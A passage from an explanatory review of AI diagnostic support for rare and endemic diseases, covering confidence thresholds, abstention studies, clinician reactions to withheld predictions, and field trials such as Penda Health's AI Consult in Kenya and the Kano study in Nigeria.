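Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the small models on ultra-rare diseases, had a *p* of 4.6%, so it would correctly diagnose 46 of 1,000 such patients. If it answered only the 100 cases where its confidence was highest (*c* = 10%), and these included all 46 correct diagnoses, it would still be right in only 46% of them. The same limit for the other seven small models was between 7% and 43%. Better confidence scores cannot raise this limit, because they only select among diagnoses the model has already made.

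DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning had a *p* of 18.6%, or 186 correct diagnoses among 1,000 patients. If it answered only 100 cases, the upper limit on its accuracy would therefore be 100%, but its actual accuracy would depend on how well its confidence identified the cases it had diagnosed correctly. Llama-3.1-8B also has a limit of 100% if it answers only 2–3% of cases, but its actual accuracy on those cases was about 11%.

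DeepSeek did much better in practice. In the tenth of cases where it was most confident, it was right about 76% of the time if ties in confidence were broken in its favour. This result is fragile, though, because with random tie-breaking only one DeepSeek configuration reached 50% accuracy, instead of three.

A developer whose system fails this check can use a more accurate model, answer fewer cases or suggest more diseases per case. If a case counts as correct when the disease is among five suggestions, Llama-3.1-8B's limit at 10% coverage rises from 46% to 84%, but a clinician then has to work out which of the five is right.

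### Stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases

The simplest measure of confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. On ultra-rare diseases, the small models' numbers were far too high. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 42 percentage points on less rare diseases and 73 points on ultra-rare ones.

An overconfident model could still help choose which cases to hand over to a clinician if its confidence were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 51% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Yet Qwen was right in only 16% of the cases where it was most confident, because it answered so few cases correctly overall.

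The models also gave very few distinct confidence scores. On ultra-rare cases, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same score so often that a cut-off meant to select a tenth of the cases selected 92% of them, and only 5% of those answers were right. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are not a safe substitute, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B's tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

### The gap between the first two candidates

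A phenotype ranker gives every disease or gene a score, so a developer might trust the cases with the highest top scores. But some patients' findings raise the scores of many candidates at once. The score of candidate *d* for patient *x* can be split into two parts:

score(*d*, *x*) = level shared by all candidates for *x* + part specific to *d*

Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes the level common to both. A patient whose top two candidates score 0.60 and 0.40 has a much clearer leading candidate than one whose top two score 0.90 and 0.89, even though the latter's top score is higher.

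Working from findings alone, Exomiser ranked the right gene first in 13.3% of the 939 ultra-rare cases. In the tenth of cases with the largest score gap between its first two candidates, it was right in 29.0% (95% confidence interval 18% to 43%). The top score alone could not pick out a tenth of the cases, because 228 tied for the highest value. Exomiser was still wrong in about seven in ten of the cases selected by gap, so a clinician should treat a large gap as a reason to look at a suggestion first, not as a diagnosis.

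The team's own ranker reached 81.0% accuracy in its selected tenth, but this figure depends on the correction for shared sources described earlier, and it fell to 12.3% under the stricter correction. Either way, the ranker was two to three times as accurate on the cases selected using the gap as it was overall.

When the team applied one confidence threshold across all prevalence groups, the ranker marked 200 of 2,000 cases as confident and got 58 of them wrong. In 41 of those 58, the suggested disease had no measurable relation to the real one. Another 15 would have pointed doctors to a suitable genetic test, but in 7 of these the suggested disease was inherited differently from the real one, so a family could receive the wrong estimate of the risk to their next child.

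The gap has another weakness that matters for endemic diseases, because it removes the shared level, which can be the evidence that no candidate fits. In a test on scientific abstracts, the team deleted some of the correct abstracts from the collection, and the gap was the worst of three signals at detecting that the right one was missing. A ranker that covers only inherited diseases could likewise place one disease clearly ahead of the others for a child with Buruli ulcer, an infection.

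### Patients who never get the mark

The gap tends to grow with the number of recorded findings. In the sample, 217 patients had only one or two findings, and the team's ranker marked none of them as confident cases. It marked 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen findings as confident cases.

The ranker was not much worse at diagnosing patients with sparse records, ranking the right disease first for 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings. But patients with sparse records could not get the mark, however good the suggestion was. This would most affect patients at a first appointment or in clinics where nobody has time to code findings in detail. Adjusting the scores for the number and type of findings would reduce the bias but lower accuracy in the selected tenth from 81.0% to 70.7%.

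Other confidence measures can be unfair in a different way. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) warns that if a model's confidence is less reliable for some conditions, a confidence threshold can make it answer harder or under-represented cases while deferring easier ones. Testers should therefore report how often the system answers, and how often it is right, for each group of diseases and patients.

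### Models that decline to answer

A chatbot could also decide for itself when to stop answering. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing key details from medical exam questions and adding an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged abstaining right in 78% of the questions they checked, but the models abstained in only 13% of those cases.

Reviewers agreed with 71% of the models' abstentions, which Machcha and colleagues take as evidence that models rarely abstain needlessly. But if abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, abstaining at random would have done about as well. The percentages also fit a sample of only 49 questions, with 7 abstentions, so they are very imprecise.

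The wording of the option to abstain matters too. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that models abstained less often when the option gave them less authority, and that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family were no more consistent. Adding "I don't know" to a list that already included "None of the above" made some models choose wrong answers more often.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings about incomplete information barely changed the accuracy of five models on 500 exam questions. GPT-5 was right 82–84% of the time and slightly underestimated its accuracy, which is much better than the small models did on ultra-rare diseases. The team then replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. This test is harder to interpret because the question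 could still contain enough information even though the right option was missing.

An unsure model does not always need to hand over to a clinician, since one more question might settle the diagnosis. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between diagnosing, asking for one more fact and deferring. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, without telling them how much was still hidden.

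At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. Switching models could therefore change how many patients a clinic refers, even if the models diagnosed equally well. Letting Qwen ask for more evidence, rather than only diagnose or abstain, prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

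### How clinicians react to a withheld prediction

Developers often assume that when a system defers, the clinician decides as if the system did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician treated nine patients with acute respiratory failure, described in vignettes. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or a combination of these.

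The first three cases came without AI. For the remaining six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those that were probably wrong. The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
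| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The diagnoses the AI did show may also have come to mind more easily.

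The effect was stronger among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. They missed 43% of needed treatments when the AI deferred and 30% without AI, while clinicians who had used one missed 37% when the AI deferred and 35% without it. This comparison is only exploratory, because the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. The study also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system, which wouldn't have those diagnoses, would let more wrong predictions through.

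### A clinic with few specialists

Where specialists are scarce, the number of referrals they can accept determines how many cases the system has to answer. Suppose they can see 20 of every 100 patients with an unexplained illness. The system then has to answer the other 80, and it would need a *p* of at least 72% (0.9 × 0.8) to be right in 90% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning had a *p* of 22.4% on ultra-rare diseases, so if all 100 patients had such diseases, its accuracy on the 80 it answered could not exceed 28%. Clinics with the fewest specialists therefore need the most accurate systems, but they can often run only small models.

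If no available system is accurate enough, the clinic can use the chatbot to decide which patients to see first. Danger signs, such as a stiff neck in a feverish child, should trigger an urgent referral even if the system is confident in a milder diagnosis. Agreement between two models is not a safe replacement for that rule. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that agreement was fairly reliable when both models recommended self-care, but not when both recommended an urgent review by a clinician.

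For less urgent cases, the chatbot should ask for missing findings before it defers. The nurse in the Buruli district may have typed only "sore on arm", and asking about pain could change the diagnosis. If the chatbot still defers, it should list the diseases it is considering and say that it has not ruled anything out. Jiang and colleagues also recommend keeping the list visible, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this would prevent missed treatments. The message should also tell the nurse what to do while the patient waits, such as taking a swab for the Buruli test, because the specialist may not reply for days.

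A small clinic cannot prove that its threshold is safe. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases. But the clinic can record the final diagnosis of every patient it refers and of a sample of those it treats itself. Without that sample, it would learn about needless referrals but not about cases in which the system was confident but wrong.

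## What happened when clinicians used these systems

The tests in earlier sections score a system's answers. In a clinic, a health worker decides what to do with those answers, and may ignore good advice or catch bad advice in time.

### Written questions

Clinicians tend to do much better on written cases when they can use a language model. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, physicians with a model scored 71%, compared with 43% for physicians without one. RaDaR raised doctors' accuracy on rare diseases by about 21 percentage points.

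Health workers with less training seem to benefit too. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues asked 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria to answer patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. Raters found the assisted answers more accurate, complete and empathetic. The study used only 15 questions, on maternal and newborn health, family planning and sexually transmitted infections, and it used ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

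Trials in working clinics are harder to pass than evaluations on written cases, where the patient's history is already recorded and nobody has to find a test or a drug.

### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues followed real patients from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics that the private company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat patients there without a doctor in the room. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a system called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed data from 9,347 of them.

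AI Consult runs inside the electronic medical record and used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. As the officer fills in the record, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A yellow signal comes with advice on a minor problem, and a red one warns of a critical problem.

The developers put all the local guidance in the prompt and did not fine-tune the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for an almost identical version of the system. The instructions stated that the model was supporting clinical officers in Nairobi, that treatment should follow guidelines from Kenya's Ministry of Health and the World Health Organization, and that the model shouldn't mark a test as missing if only a larger hospital would do it.

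The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the system and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 favours the system. The adjusted result therefore favours the system even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, but neither result is good evidence of a difference.

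### Raw and adjusted results

The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, which matters because the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the system and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Random assignment can easily produce such imbalances when clinics have only about six officers each on average.

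Suppose that patients at one clinic are sicker than at another. In this invented example, the system reduces failures at both clinics:

| | Failures without the system | Failures with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

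The system looks harmful in the last row only because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure was more common anyway, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

Something similar probably happened in Kenya, but Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give the number of failures by clinic and group, which would settle the question. They report that the estimates favoured the system at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

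The adjusted result is the better guide because it comes closer to comparing similar groups of patients. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that the raw count of failures was higher with the system.

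The finding is also a little less certain because the team lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the system and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few more among the missing patients could shift the result.

### Notes, prescriptions and safety

The clearest improvement was in the officers' notes. The physicians' panel reviewed 2,000 records and rated those from officers who had the system higher for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness (1.68). However, officers could copy the system's text into their notes, so some of the gain may reflect better writing rather than better care.

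What officers did for patients changed much less:

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients with correct antibiotic decision | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Antimalarial drugs given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |
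| Patients who died or went to hospital | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and several groups were too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. Officers with the system classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). The team suggests that the system had already recognised some of those patients as diabetic, but did not plan to test this.

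Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the system, while running the model cost about $0.04. This comparison leaves out the cost of software, computers and training, and the team made it after seeing the main results.

The reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the system. A trial of this size could still miss a harm that affects one patient in several thousand.

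### Advice that clinicians ignored

The panel also read 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Much of the system's potential benefit may therefore have been lost because of how officers responded to its advice.

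Korom and colleagues had better results in a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the same clinics between January and April 2025, apparently because Penda worked harder to get officers to use the system. Penda in effect randomly chose which half of the officers at each clinic got AI Consult, although the study is sometimes called observational. For the first month, those officers received training but no further encouragement. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers.

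Before this campaign, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups. (For officers without the system, the software recorded alerts and kept them hidden.) The share then fell to 20% among officers with the system and stayed at about 40% among the others. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a sample of the visits without knowing which officers had the system:

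| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. Coaching may not fully explain the later gains, because Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during that month. The randomised trial added no incentives to use the system, which may be one reason officers so often ignored it.

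The physicians rated written records, so this study has the same weakness as the trial's review of notes. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction. An LLM judge may favour notes that another model from the same company helped to write.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians used the system said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

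Clinicians also sometimes follow bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version that officers had to open manually. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the system removed a risk present in the first version of the officer's notes. Agreement with guidelines is evidently a weak test of safety, since the system scored 99% on it but gave harmful advice in about one case in thirteen.

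### Two opinions of the same notes in Kano

A study in Nigeria tested directly whether better notes mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The model was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*

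After seeing the model's feedback, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and they said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians saw almost no improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points, from 38%.

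Senior doctors who had never met the patients also graded the plans for 59 of them, and found errors 16 points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients saw a drop of only 4 points, again within the range of chance. Many of the disagreements concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The senior doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. Either way, the gap is a reason for caution about the Kenyan findings on notes, which also came from reviewers who had only the record.

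Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. Before the feedback, the workers ordered malaria tests for 54% of patients, although only 2.6% had malaria. After the feedback, they ordered them for 50%, still about twice the physicians' rate of 24%. They also ordered more anaemia tests, but nearly all the extra tests went to people without anaemia. About 11% of patients were anaemic, and the workers' plans missed almost all of them both before and after the feedback.

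The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third. Developers often rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, but these workers were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

Part of the problem was that the model had only the worker's written notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. The study can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner, because only the physicians' plans were carried out.

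### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Even advice that a clinician follows may not change the patient's outcome. A correct suggestion of Buruli ulcer is of little use to a clinic that can't get the test or the antibiotics. Penda's clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies, so this problem is probably smaller there than in a rural health post. But officers using AI Consult still asked for advice that considered which drugs were available locally, and Penda had to stop an early version from calling for tests that its clinics couldn't do.

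Many errors also do no lasting harm. For example, most people with a cold recover even if they are given an unnecessary antibiotic. Korom and colleagues' results imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors (an invented figure) led to a treatment failure, the system would prevent only about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits.

Small effects on rare outcomes need very large trials. For a trial like the Kenyan one, the approximate number of patients is

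total patients = 2 × 7.85 × 1.5 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the failure rates without and with the system. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. The Kenyan team included the 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

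| Failure rate without the system | Failure rate with the system | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.86% | more than 400,000 |

The Kenyan team had planned for a halving of failures, shown in the first row. Its best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000, which is close to the second row. The third row comes from the invented figure above. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

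Measures based on patients' reports can make good care look bad. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients in the second group probably expected an antibiotic and went looking for one. The Kenyan trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a failure, so an officer who correctly refused an antibiotic could have looked worse than one who prescribed it unnecessarily.

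### Regional and rare diseases in these trials

The Kenyan trial compared a system with no system, not GPT-4o with and without Kenyan guidance, so even a clear benefit would not have shown whether the guidance contributed. A system can help without any special knowledge. In the NPR story, a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. His heart rate was high, so an alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri knew how to examine a heart but needed a reminder to do it.

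The trial also probably tested little of what the model knew about regional diseases, because most patients had common complaints such as fevers, coughs and stomach problems. Only 59 of the 9,347 patients received a drug for malaria, and the trial reports no separate results for any rare disease. Korom and colleagues instructed the model to consider local disease patterns "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". That makes sense in Nairobi, but in a clinic in the Buruli district the same instruction could lead the model to leave out the diagnosis the nurse most needs.

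Some officers noticed gaps in the guidance, and one asked in Korom and colleagues' survey for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. No published field trial appears to have tested whether adding such guidelines, through retrieval or fine-tuning, improves care over the same model without them. A team could compare the two versions in a district where an endemic disease is common. Using laboratory results as the outcome, as in Kano, would require far fewer patients than using treatment failure.

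A study in Rwanda should at least show how a general model handles real conversations with rural patients. Rutunda and colleagues found that models outscored Rwandan clinicians on written questions, but those questions had already been tidied up for an advice line. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to record 800 consultations by community health workers in two north-western districts. Software would translate each recording from Kinyarwanda into English, and GPT-4 would decide whether the patient should go to a health centre. The health workers would never see its answer, a design called a silent trial.

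Panels of Rwandan general practitioners then judge the decisions of both the health worker and the model, first from the transcript alone and again after learning how the patient fared over the next 5 to 14 days. The second judgement matters more, because a transcript can't include a symptom that nobody asked about. The design can't show whether health workers would follow the model's advice.

The team began recruiting in July 2025 and expected results by the end of that year. In July 2026, PATH, the non-profit behind the study, still listed only the protocol and a press release on its web page *Large language models for health equity*.
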